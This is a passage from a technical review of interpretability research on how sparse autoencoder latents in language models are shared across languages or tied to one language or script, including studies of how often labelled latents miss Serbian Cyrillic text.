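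If the latents were only correlated with the meaning, a swap made with them should not carry over so well between languages. But this evidence comes from one simple question about a very common word. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are a biased sample of successes. The multilingual case therefore shows that such sharing exists in a production model, but not how common it is.

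### Models trained on different language mixtures

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama were each trained on one mixture of languages, so studying them can't show whether the mixture affects sharing. To test this, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained their own models in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They used English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the data and the other four splitting the rest equally. They trained models on each mixture in two sizes, one with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters and the other with 4 layers and about 69 million. They also trained a 12-layer model with no English.

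They trained the transcoders on equal amounts of text from all five languages, regardless of the mixture each model was trained on, to avoid a bias toward the dominant language. Because only the models' mixture varied, the results reflect what the models share and can't be explained by the transcoders' training text.

For each latent, they counted the 16-token passages in each language on which it fired at least once, and turned the counts into shares p_l that add up to 1. The latent's multilingual score is the entropy of those shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

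score = −(Σ p_l log p_l) / log 5

A latent that fires equally in all five languages scores 1, and one that fires in only one scores 0. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. A latent with 80% of its firings in English and 5% in each of the others scores 0.48. One that fires only in English and French, equally in each, scores 0.43. The scores are close, but the first latent might be of some use on Arabic text, while the second is of no use there.

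The score, averaged over each layer with more weight on latents that fire often, was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones and lower again toward the end. This pattern held for every mixture and for the model without English, which peaked in layers 5 and 6. Harrasse and colleagues also found high scores in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model released by Meta. The 4-layer models had no such peak, which suggests that a model needs some minimum depth for it. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that a shared space is "a fundamental architectural property". Five languages and very small models are too little evidence for that claim, but English clearly isn't necessary for sharing to appear.

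The study also reports that language-specific latents overlap heavily, from about 77% with English in the 20% mixture to 84% in the 90% mixture. I put no weight on these figures because they conflict with the paper's definition, which counts a latent as specific to a language if at least half of the passages on which it fires are in that language. A latent could be specific to both French and English only if exactly half its passages were in each, so the overlap should be close to zero.

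When English makes up 90% of the training text, Arabic makes up only 2.5%, or about 89 million of the 12-layer model's 3.55 billion tokens. The model trained on that mixture gave the wrong answer to the Arabic version of a prompt asking for the opposite of "men". A group of latents for men and women, present for most of the other languages, was missing from the Arabic computation. The group appeared when English was reduced to 50% of the training text, and adding it artificially in the 90% model produced the right answer. The transcoders had seen as much Arabic as English, so the fault was probably in the model rather than the transcoders.

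Even in the evenly mixed model, the latents that mattered for the answer fired more strongly in English than in other languages. Harrasse and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the tokenizer. It breaks Arabic words into fragments, 89% of which carry no meaning on their own, compared with 58% for English. The first few layers must then reassemble the words, which weakens the signal that reaches the shared latents. An Arabic sentence can therefore activate the right latent too weakly to pass its threshold.

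All of these studies look for sharing inside a single model. In *Linguistic Universals*, a short workshop paper, Zhou and Salhan (2025) propose looking for it between models that share no parameters or vocabulary. They plan to use Goldfish, a set of monolingual models covering 350 languages. They would train separate SAEs for each model, run translations of the same sentences through the models, and pair latents from different languages whose activations correlate. Each pair of languages would be scored by the average correlation of its paired latents.

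The paper describes the method without reporting results. Zhou and Salhan expect the universal latents to include ones for punctuation, numerals and brackets. One control shuffles the order of the latents in one language before matching, but this wouldn't change the score because the best possible matching doesn't depend on their order. Shuffling the sentences is a useful control because it breaks the link between translations. If the original matches still score higher than the shuffled ones, it would suggest that models learn similar concepts independently from different languages. It wouldn't show that one dictionary can serve several languages, because the latents would belong to different models.

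### Why a mostly English model would share

The simplest explanation is that a model has a limited number of parameters, and learning "plural" once takes fewer of them than learning it 23 times. If the later layers already use a certain direction to choose plural verbs, a model that starts to learn Turkish can reuse much of that computation by having its early layers map Turkish plurals onto the same direction. This would also explain why sharing peaks in the middle layers, since the first layers have to process the words of a particular language and the last layers have to produce them.

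Brinkmann and colleagues go further and suggest that one dominant language may help. A model that learns English in depth might form robust general concepts that make other languages easier to learn, while a model trained on a balanced mixture might start with separate concepts for each language and never merge them. They cite an experiment by Schäfer and co-workers, in which small models learned English and an artificial copy of it with different tokens. When data were scarce, the models did better in both languages with an unbalanced mixture than with an even one.

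There is little evidence for the stronger claim that a dominant language promotes sharing. If it did, we'd expect Llama to share more than Aya, but overlap across languages was about the same in both. The two models differ in many other ways, though, so this isn't a clean test. In Harrasse and colleagues' models, sharing appeared with and without a dominant language, and the model trained on the most English-heavy mixture failed on the Arabic antonym. The evidence so far is consistent with the more modest view that a model can develop shared concepts from a very unbalanced mixture, but a language still needs enough text to connect to them.

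A representation shared across languages can still favor one of them. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that models represent meaning as concepts more than as English words, but they expect those concepts to be biased toward the way English handles them. Languages divide things up differently. For example, Finnish has many more grammatical cases than German, and the same noun can be masculine in one language and feminine in another. A direction that fits English best will fit other languages less well, and a latent trained mostly on English will tend to have the same bias.

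Shared concepts may also have practical benefits. Brinkmann and colleagues think they help explain an earlier finding by Li and co-workers that training a model to avoid toxic text in one language also reduces toxicity in others. If so, some latents for harmful content probably work across languages too, though Brinkmann and colleagues didn't test this.

### The concepts and languages tested

Nearly all of this evidence comes from concepts that are easy to share across languages. Plurals and past tense occur in almost every paragraph of English, so a dictionary has many chances to learn them. Opposites, seasons, days of the week and famous bridges are also common, and most languages have simple words for them. Brinkmann and colleagues used only categories annotated in at least six languages, which excludes anything specific to one language. These tests leave out the concepts most likely to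 be missing from an English-heavy dictionary, such as local slurs and coded political terms.

Latents for grammar aren't always shared across languages, either. Harrasse and colleagues found that when their models had to predict a function word, such as the preposition in "a piece of", the latents involved were mostly language-specific. This is consistent with the sharing that Brinkmann and colleagues measured for number and gender, because a model can use one direction for "plural" in every language and still need separate mechanisms to choose between "of" and "de". But it means that such sharing can't be assumed for grammar in general.

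The choice of languages is similarly favourable. Brinkmann and colleagues worked with the 23 that Aya supports, which include Hindi, Hebrew and Vietnamese but not Serbian or Swahili. Harrasse and colleagues used five major languages, and the published examples from Claude mostly use English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Greek. Averages over these languages are weak evidence about a language with very little text, and Karne's Serbian results are a reason not to extrapolate.

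Most of these studies also have a selection effect that adding more languages wouldn't fix. They start from latents already in a dictionary and check where those latents fire, so they miss any concept that has no latent. A dictionary could have thousands of latents that work well in 23 languages and still lack one for a Swahili idiom, and the overlap figures wouldn't show it.

### The firing threshold

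Whether a latent counts as shared across languages also depends on the activation threshold. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fires most strongly on the bridge and more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the time the latent fires, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. If it fires weakly on a Greek sentence, it might therefore be responding to a mention of the bridge in Greek, or only to a mention of another landmark.

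Suppose a latent fires at 10 on English threats, 2 on Swahili threats, and 2 on English sentences that are angry but harmless. It looks shared between the two languages with a cutoff of 1 and specific to English with a cutoff of 5. No single cutoff catches the Swahili threats without also catching the angry English sentences. A separate, lower cutoff for Swahili would work only if the latent stayed below 2 on harmless Swahili text.

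Harrasse and colleagues found that latents looked consistently more language-specific when scored on only the 100 passages where each fired most strongly than when every firing was counted. Inspecting only the strongest examples therefore tends to underestimate sharing across languages, while counting every nonzero firing includes many that have little to do with the latent's label. Brinkmann and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking latents by their influence on a probe, but their method also needs a cutoff. A latent that ranks 30th in French and 35th in Turkish counts as influential only in French, even if it does nearly the same job in both languages.

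## Latents tied to one language or script

Besides shared latents, dictionaries contain latents that fire almost only on text in one language. How much these latents show about a dictionary's coverage of that language depends on what they respond to. For example, a latent that fires on nearly every Thai token helps to distinguish Thai from other languages, but it is not evidence that the dictionary has a latent for a Thai slur.

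### Scoring how specific a latent is

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took 100 sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in 200 languages, and ran them through the models in English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. For a latent s and a language L, their monolinguality score is

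ν(s, L) = μ(s, L) − γ(s, L)

where μ is the latent's average firing strength over all tokens of L, and γ is the mean of its averages in the other nine languages. In each layer, they ranked all latents by ν and called the top ones language-specific. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the top four latents for each language scored far above a randomly chosen one. In most languages the best latent was also well ahead of the second.

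Because ν subtracts the average activation over the other languages, a latent can score well for two languages at once. Suppose one latent averages 20 on Chinese and 1 on each of the other nine languages, so its score for Chinese is 19. Another averages 30 on Spanish, 28 on Portuguese and 0 elsewhere. Its score for Spanish is 30 − 28/9, or about 27, although it fires almost as strongly on Portuguese. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked latent for French was also among the top two for Spanish.

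The score also favours latents that fire frequently. A latent for a Spanish idiom that fires at strength 40 on one token in 10,000 averages only 0.004, so it will not rank near the top.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, count how often a latent fires instead of how strongly. Their method, SAE-LAPE (the last four letters stand for language activation probability entropy), starts from p_k, the share of tokens in language k on which the latent fires. Dividing each p_k by the sum over all languages gives shares p′_k that add up to 1, and the entropy of those shares is

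LAPE = −Σ p′_k ln p′_k

This measure is Harrasse and colleagues' multilingual score without the rescaling, and it counts tokens instead of passages. Andrylie and colleagues add three conditions. The latent must fire on more than 10% of the tokens in some language and in at least 98% of that language's passages, and its firing rate in every other language must be below half its highest rate. A latent that fires on 40% of Thai tokens and 15% of Vietnamese tokens can count as Thai-specific, but if it fired on 25% of Vietnamese tokens, it would count as shared.

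The main test of SAE-LAPE used Llama 3.2 1B, with dictionaries that the research group EleutherAI had trained on the MLP outputs of all 16 layers. Each dictionary has about 131,000 latents, 32 of which can be active on each token. Across 15 languages and about 2 million latents, SAE-LAPE found 540 language-specific latents, mostly in the middle and late layers. It found another 503 that were shared between languages, and those shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers.

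The number of latents specific to a language is a poor guide to how well a dictionary covers that language, and the two may even be inversely related. EleutherAI trained the dictionaries on a sample that was 74% English, 8% German, 7% Spanish, 7% French and 4% Italian. These five languages had fewer language-specific latents than the other ten, including Thai and Korean, which don't appear in the breakdown. Andrylie and colleagues suspect that the English latents are more finely divided, so many of them fire on less than 10% of tokens and fail the test. If so, the dictionary may represent a language with many qualifying latents only coarsely.

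### Removing and boosting the latents

To check that the model uses these latents, Deng and colleagues removed their directions from the activations. With d as the latent's direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

x′ = x − (d · x) d

This deletes everything the activation contains along d on every token, even where the latent didn't fire. Removing the top two latents for a language made the model much worse at predicting text in that language but barely changed its predictions in other languages. The size of the effect varied a lot between layers. In some layers, removing both French latents together hurt French more than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, with no such extra damage to Spanish or Japanese.

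Andrylie and colleagues changed all of a language's latents at once, in every layer. To each activation they added each latent's direction, scaled by the latent's highest recorded strength and a factor α, so a negative α suppresses the latent and a positive one boosts it. They then measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. With α at −0.1, suppressing the Portuguese latents raised perplexity on Portuguese by 484, from about 28, and on English by 4.5. Suppressing the French latents raised perplexity on French by 2.5. By contrast, boosting the Portuguese latents with α at 0.1 left perplexity on Portuguese almost unchanged but raised it on Spanish by about 320.

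Boosting could also change the language the model wrote in. With an empty prompt, stronger boosts made the model write in the target language more often, but also made more of its output incoherent.

The effects were much less language-specific on XWinograd, where the model chooses between two ways of resolving an ambiguous sentence and guessing gives 50% accuracy. Suppressing the Japanese latents in all layers cut accuracy from 60% to 52% in Japanese and from 81% to 52% in English. Suppressing the French latents changed nothing, even in French. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed latents only in layers 3 to 13, accuracy hardly changed. The latents clearly matter for producing fluent text in a language, but these results are poor evidence that they hold what the model knows in that language.

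Deng and colleagues used these latents to decide where to intervene when changing a model's output language. A common method adds a fixed vector to every activation, which also disturbs text that should stay as it is. They added the vector only on tokens where the source language's top latents fired. In 21 of 27 combinations of model and language, doing this in three layers had a higher success rate than adding the vector everywhere in one layer, although for Thai in Llama the rate fell from 88% to 78%. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that this kind of control needs dictionaries trained on multilingual text.

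### Where the model settles on a language

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) ran a finer test of what these latents do at output. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. At a single layer, they copied the last-token activation from the good prompt into the bad one and let the model continue. If the output switches to English, the copied activation carried the choice of language. To separate language from content, they also tried copying an activation from a different sentence, copying the average activation over all the good prompts, and adding the average difference between the activations of good and bad prompts.

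In Gemma 3 4B (34 layers), all four versions began to turn the output into English at layers 15 and 16, so the activation there generally pushes the output toward English. Content transferred one layer later. On a reading test with four options, copying the activation from the same question in another language raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while an activation from a different question left it near chance. Most other target languages were settled only around layers 22 to 24, and even there the switch often failed. It worked for up to 44% of outputs when the bad prompt asked for Khmer and the good one for Chinese, but for only 8% with Ukrainian and Russian.

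Qian and Scherrer then tried to reproduce the switch to English with latents from Gemma Scope 2. They hand-picked three to seven latents per layer, checking that each matched the languages in question, then removed the bad prompt's latents, added the good prompt's, or did both. English output stayed at its normal 0–5%, compared with 76–97% for three of the four whole-activation versions. The choice of latents probably doesn't explain the failure, because even the 50 best latents together could account for only about half of the direction that produces the switch, compared with about 80% of the corresponding direction at layer 13.

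At layers 24 and 25, 50 latents accounted for 91–95% of the direction separating two closely related languages (Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, or Ukrainian and Russian), yet changing those latents didn't change the output language. This is weaker evidence against a causal role than it looks, because even copying the whole activation switched the language of only 6–7% of outputs, against 0–3% without any change.

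The order of the stages was the same in two other models, but the dictionaries did worse:

| Model | Pull toward English | Content | Specific target language | Dictionary's fidelity | Latents switch output to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | layer 16 | layer 17 | layer 24 | 0.90–0.96 | No |
| Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) | layer 18 | layer 19 | layer 28 | 0.45–0.73 | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | layer 13 | layer 14 | layer 24 | 0.26–0.55 | Not tested |

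Fidelity is 1 − ‖x − x̂‖/‖x‖, so 1 means a perfect reconstruction. Qian and Scherrer didn't run the test on Llama Scope because its reconstruction error was so large. They measured fidelity only on the last token of a translation prompt, an unusual position, so the low figures can't be attributed to language alone.

These results are compatible with those of Andrylie and colleagues, who changed the output language by altering many latents on every token in every layer. Qian and Scherrer altered a handful on one token in one layer. The model may represent its choice of language in many places at once, in which case a single latent could indicate the language accurately but have little effect on it.

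### The Tiny Aya dictionaries

All the dictionaries so far were trained on text with a heavy or undisclosed share of English. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* instead describes SAEs trained on a balanced selection of text in 61 languages from CulturaX, a multilingual web corpus. Farseen Shaikh, an independent researcher, and two teammates in the lab's open-science programme trained them for Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion parameters that Cohere Labs built for more than 70 languages. The model has four variants that share one base, named Global (balanced), Fire (South Asia), Earth (Africa and West Asia) and Water (East and Southeast Asia). The team trained one dictionary of 16,384 latents for each variant, at layer 28 of 36. The dictionaries had good overall reconstruction, explaining about 95% of the variation, and almost no dead latents.

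The team ran the dictionaries on about 1,000 FLORES-200 sentences in each of 61 languages and first measured firing density, the average number of latents that fire per token. In the Global variant it was about 645 for Irish, 398 for Welsh, 218 for Yoruba and Malagasy, 143 for English, 103 for Hindi and 90 for Gujarati.

The tokenizer could affect latent density, since a language broken into small fragments might need a different number of latents per token. But density had only a weak negative correlation with fragmentation (−0.16), and it still varied 2.4-fold across the languages other than Irish and Welsh. Counting latents per character does change the order, moving Gujarati from last place to the middle. Irish is also slightly more fragmented than English, so the tokenizer may explain part of its extreme value.

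It is unclear what a high density means. Cohere Labs suggests that the model may do more processing for some languages, or that the dictionary may reconstruct their activations from many weak latents instead of the few strong ones it uses for other languages. Reconstruction error for each language would help distinguish these explanations, but the post reports it only for each dictionary as a whole.

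The density gap nearly produced a false result because the team had planned to call a latent language-specific if at least 60% of its firings were in one language. By that rule, the Global dictionary had 941 language-specific latents, 752 of them Irish. As a simplified example, suppose a latent fires on 6.45% of Irish tokens, 1.43% of English tokens and 1.43% of tokens in a third language as dense as English. With equal amounts of text, 69% of its firings are in Irish, so it counts as Irish. But Irish also has 4.5 times as many firings as English across all latents, so relative to each language's density, this latent is equally common in all three.

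The team therefore gave each language the same total number of firings before calculating the shares. This left 226 language-specific latents. Of these, 93 were still Irish, and Irish and Welsh together made up 52%. Forty of the 61 languages had one or none.

The same problem can affect other studies. SAE-LAPE's firing rates correct for the amount of text in each language, but not for density, the number of latents that fire per token. This hardly matters in Llama 3.2 1B, because the dictionary lets 32 latents fire on every token, whatever the language. The Gemma Scope dictionaries have no such limit, so a language with higher density could have more latents counted as specific to it for that reason alone.

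After the correction, the latents in the four dictionaries fell into three groups. Script-specific latents have at least half of their firings in one writing system, universal latents fire broadly across scripts, and mixed latents are the rest.

| Kind of latent | Global | Fire | Earth | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 12,504 | 12,909 | 12,631 | 12,518 |
| Mixed | 2,640 | 2,504 | 2,680 | 2,791 |
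| Script-specific | 975 | 717 | 844 | 832 |
| Language-specific | 226 | 233 | 197 | 203 |

In the Global variant, about 76% of the latents were universal, 6% script-specific and 1.4% language-specific. The 76% is probably too high, for two reasons. An average of 64 latents fired per token during training, but about 140 fire with the thresholds in the released dictionaries, and some of the extra, weak firings will make a latent look broader than it is. The sentences also come from parallel news-style text that repeats the same names and Latin-script technical terms in every language. The team did not vary the cutoffs, layer, random seed or width.

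The near-identical counts suggest that regional training reuses existing latents more than it adds new ones. But the team trained the four dictionaries separately, so a latent in one has no fixed counterpart in another, and the dictionaries could contain different latents despite their similar counts. The team plans to settle this with a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on two models together.

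The dictionaries' training text did not include six African languages (Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Wolof, Xhosa and Zulu). This weakens any conclusion about Earth, the variant meant for their region. A universal latent learned from other languages might well fire on Zulu, so Cohere Labs' claim that the dictionaries "can't represent them" is too strong. A simple test would be to count the universal latents that fire on the Zulu text in FLORES-200.

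### Script, grammar, identity or concept

Much of what these latents do depends on script. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, converted FLORES sentences from other alphabets into Latin letters and repeated a LAPE-based selection of latents. The words and their order stayed the same, so latents that track the language itself should have been selected again. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between the latents selected for the original and romanised text was typically below 0.3, where 1 would mean identical sets. The romanised text also shared almost no latents with English. Larger models, which understand romanised text better, showed the same split.

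Shuffling the words of each sentence changed the active latents much less than romanising the text did. For Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the languages written in Cyrillic, the overlap with the original latents often exceeded 0.7. These latents therefore respond mostly to characters and words, and much less to syntax. However, automatic romanisation produces spellings that few people use, so everyday romanised Hindi might overlap more with the original latents.

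A name or script can activate one language's latents in text written in another. Andrylie and colleagues' language identifier, which counts how many of each language's latents fire on a text, did nearly as well as fastText, a standard language identification tool. But it labelled a German sentence about the Russian chess player Olga Girya as Russian. The sentence gave her name in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and one Russian latent in layer 10 fired on both spellings. The dictionaries also had 26 Russian latents and only 13 German ones, which biases the count toward Russian.

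But script can't be the only factor, since Spanish, French and Portuguese share an alphabet and still have latents of their own. Deng and colleagues tested the role of context with sentences that end in a noun from another language. After a Spanish beginning, a French or Korean noun activated the Spanish latents more than the same noun did on its own, and activated the French or Korean latents less. The effect was stronger for French nouns than for Korean ones. The latents thus respond to the language of the passage as well as that of the word itself. The test used five simple sentences per language, all generated by GPT-4o.

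The Tiny Aya team tested whether the latents that identify Thai also indicate the quality of an answer. They had the Global variant write 30 answers to Thai prompts, compared the strength of the Thai latents with a quality score from another language model, and found no visible relationship (a correlation of 0.05). In one answer, the model described Ayutthaya, Thailand's former royal capital, as an Indian television actress, in fluent Thai. The Thai latents dropped only in the one answer where the model stopped writing in Thai. With 30 answers, the test can rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one.

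The evidence on grammar comes mostly from auto-interpretation labels. Andrylie and colleagues labeled latents for word endings and particles in the early layers, and for phrases and sentence structure in later ones. The Tiny Aya team checked four latents by hand and found one for the Javanese relative pronoun "sing", one for German pronouns and particles, one for Nepali verb endings and one for Thai script. Other labels were wrong, such as a "Japanese politeness" latent that fired most strongly on a Tamil token. Brinkmann and colleagues' removal tests on shared grammatical latents are much stronger evidence than these labels and hand checks.

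For coverage, the most important claim is that some latents capture concepts belonging to one language's culture. Andrylie and colleagues report two Korean latents for King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, and others for "Thailand" in Thai and "Brazil" in Portuguese. But these latents passed SAE-LAPE's filters, so each of the Korean ones fires in at least 98% of the Korean passages, which cannot nearly all be about a fifteenth-century king. The labels came from the 40 strongest examples, so they probably describe only what activates the latents most strongly, while the latents respond to Korean text in general. The labels' scores fit this explanation, with a precision of 0.85 but a recall of 0.64. Thailand and Brazil are also concepts that appear in English text.

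No study in this group could have found a latent for an idiom or a slur. Deng and colleagues' score averages over all tokens, and SAE-LAPE discards any latent that fires on less than 10% of tokens. The Tiny Aya taxonomy has no such filter, but it is based on 1,000 news-style sentences per language, and most slurs never appear in them.

The dictionaries may have had little room for such latents. With 61 languages in equal shares and about 16,000 live latents, Templeton and colleagues' rule of thumb implies that a concept found in only one language must appear about once in every 270 of that language's tokens to have an even chance of getting its own latent. Relative pronouns and verb endings are that common, but most idioms and insults are far rarer. A direct test, similar to the one with London's boroughs, would list expressions that exist only in Korean, confirm that the model understands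 them, and check for each one whether any latent fires on it but not on Korean text in general.

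## How reliably shared latents fire on the same sentence in a rarer language or script

A latent can fire on passages about the same thing in a dozen languages and still miss many sentences about it in each language. To measure these misses, a researcher has to take sentences with a known meaning, change only the language or script, and count how often the latent stops firing.

### Serbian in two scripts

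Translation changes a sentence's vocabulary and word order, and often its script. When a latent fires on the English version but not on the Hindi one, it is hard to tell which change was responsible. Serbian allows a more controlled comparison because it is written in both Cyrillic and Latin, and fixed rules convert Cyrillic text to Latin without loss. "Мачка спава" and "Mačka spava" (the cat is sleeping) are the same words in the same order, but a language model receives almost entirely different tokens for them. A latent that fires on both is therefore unlikely to be responding to the letters.

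*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, March 2026) used this property in a small study of 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English and both Serbian scripts. The study tested five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, using Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries of about 65,000 latents. For each sentence, Karne recorded which latents fired on the last token and compared the sets.

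The comparison uses the Jaccard overlap. If A and B are the sets of latents that fire on two sentences, then

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Suppose latents 3, 8, 15, 21 and 40 fire on the Latin version of a sentence, and latents 3, 8, 15, 21 and 57 on the Cyrillic version. Four latents are in both sets and six are in at least one, so J = 4/6, or 0.67. Each set shares 80% of its latents with the other, so the overlap figure understates how much two sets of similar size have in common. For sets of equal size, the shared proportion is 2J/(1 + J). The measure also ignores firing strength.

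| Comparison | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence, other script | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Reworded sentence, both in Latin script | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated sentence, other script | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated sentence, both in Latin script | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

As models get larger, the overlap between scripts rises and the overlap between unrelated sentences falls, so the gap grows from 0.08 to 0.44. Karne concludes that changing the script changes the set of latents less than rewording the sentence does. This holds for models with at least 4 billion parameters, but in the smallest model rewording changed the set less.

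In the 27-billion-parameter model, two unrelated Serbian sentences shared as many latents when one was in Latin and the other in Cyrillic as when both were in Latin. If many of the latents firing on the last token were tied to one script, pairs written only in Latin would have shared more, as they did in the 270-million-parameter model. These figures are rough because they come from 30 sentences and three or four layers per model.

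### English, Russian and Serbian

In June, Karne published a larger study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*. It used 300 sentences from FLORES+, a successor to FLORES-200, about 100 each from news, children's educational text and travel guides. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin, and each version has a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and two native speakers per language checked them. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian without changes, and corrected the rest.

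The main model was Gemma 3 27B, with Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries of 16,384 latents at every layer. Each pair of sentence versions isolates one change. The figures in the last column are approximate because they come from applying the formula for sets of equal size to the average overlap.

| What differs between the two texts | Texts compared | Mean overlap | Latents in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 | about 84% |
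| Wording | English and English paraphrase | 0.63 | about 77% |
| Language | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 | about 67% |
| Script, language and wording | English and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | about 56% |
| All of these and the meaning | English and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | about 23% |

An English sentence and a reworded Russian translation use different alphabets and share almost no tokens, yet in the lower-middle layers more than half the latents that fire on one also fire on the other. The overlap reached 0.57 there and declined in later layers, which agrees with the earlier evidence that sharing peaks in the middle of the network.

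The ordering was similar in smaller Gemma models and in a dictionary with 16 times as many latents. It also broadly held in Llama-3.1-8B with the Llama Scope dictionaries, but the overlap between the Serbian scripts was much lower there, at 0.48. The lower overlap could come from the model, the dictionary's training text or how the dictionary enforces sparsity.

### How often the latents miss

An overlap of 0.73 between the scripts means about one latent in six drops out when the script changes. To find out which latents drop out and when, Karne first selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and the paraphrase of its Russian translation. The two texts share little besides their meaning, so a latent that fires on both is probably responding to that meaning.

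The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents. A language model then sorted the labels and discarded about a third, mostly because they described the form of the text instead of its content. That left between 287 and 796 latents in each of the four layers for which Neuronpedia had labels. The miss rate is the share of cases in which such a latent stays silent on another version of the sentence:

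miss rate = (latent–sentence pairs with no firing on the new version) / (all latent–sentence pairs)

Of the 1,392 pairs at layer 53, the latents missed about 102 when the new version was an English paraphrase and about 482 when it was the Serbian sentence in Cyrillic.

| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, average of both scripts | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic misses relative to Latin |
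|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 21.0% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 (0.91–1.12) |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 21.5% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 (1.01–1.20) |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 24.1% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 30.1% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 (1.23–1.48) |

Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. At layer 53, the latents failed to fire on Serbian about four times as often as on reworded English. Between layers 16 and 53, the English miss rate halved while the Serbian one rose by 9 points.

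The latents respond to content, since at layer 53 they fired on only about 5% of sentences unrelated to the original. At layer 16 they fired on 22–23% of them, so a firing there is weaker evidence that the latent has detected related content.

The comparison with English and Russian probably exaggerates the gap. Every latent in the pool had already fired on one English and one Russian version of the sentence, so it was more likely to fire on rewordings in those two languages. An erratic latent enters the pool only with the sentences on which it happened to fire, and whatever triggered it in the English original is more likely to be present in an English paraphrase than in a Serbian translation. Karne acknowledges this and treats the absolute size of the gap as an upper bound. Selecting the latents on English and Serbian, then measuring misses on Russian, would show how much of the gap remains.

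The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because neither script played a part in the selection. The words are also identical, so differences in translation can't explain the result. The Cyrillic disadvantage is the study's best-supported finding. At layer 53 it was almost the same with labels from Gemini (a ratio of 1.36) and Claude (1.35), and it persisted on the Serbian paraphrases. It appeared in all six topic groups that Karne tested when the four layers were pooled. The ratio at the deepest layer tested was 1.33 in Gemma 3 12B and 1.18 in Gemma 3 1B, though the interval for the smaller model reaches down to 1.

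### The last token

Karne counts a latent as firing on a sentence only if it fires on the last token. That token is usually a full stop, so the latent generally has to fire on a punctuation mark, where the model has gathered information about the preceding text. For example, if the latent labelled "musical instruments" fires on the word for a violin bow in the middle of a Serbian sentence but not on the final full stop, it counts as a miss.

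A monitoring system would normally check every token and raise an alarm if the latent fired on any of them, so its miss rate could be much lower than the published one, which uses only the last token. Karne also tried averaging over all tokens and taking the strongest firing anywhere in the sentence, but only for the overlap comparison. Taking the strongest firing pushed the overlap close to 1 and no longer separated related sentences from unrelated ones, so Karne used the last token. There are no miss rates for either alternative, so it is unknown how many of the Serbian misses would disappear if every token counted.

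### Why the labels don't reveal the failure

A layer 40 latent labelled "mice" fired on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a news sentence about mice cured of diabetes, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. Another, labelled "diseases and conditions", fired on a sentence about infectious diseases in every version except Serbian Latin. Both labels describe the concept correctly but don't mention where the latent fails to fire, because the labelling model is never given sentences on which the latent doesn't fire, or weak firings in rarer languages.

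Better labels of the same kind would probably not help much, since Karne found the same pattern with labels from two different models. The practical remedy is to test a latent on the same sentences in several languages and publish the miss rates with its label. Karne suggests flagging latents that respond inconsistently, or drawing the example passages from several languages, but hasn't tried either. Until someone does, a label such as "violent content" is best read as describing the latent's behavior in the languages where its strongest examples appear.

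Some misses occur on sentences that do not contain the labelled concept. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand. The label at least partly described the latent's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. For example, a latent labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands but not on one Serbian version of it. The latent is inconsistent, but a user searching for text about emergency preparedness would not have missed anything relevant.

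The miss rates therefore measure how consistently a latent fires across versions of a sentence, not how often it detects what its label describes. The misses that matter to a user are those where the sentence does contain the concept. One person, who could see the script, judged 60 cases, and that isn't enough to tell whether such misses are also more common in Cyrillic.

### A possible role for the firing threshold

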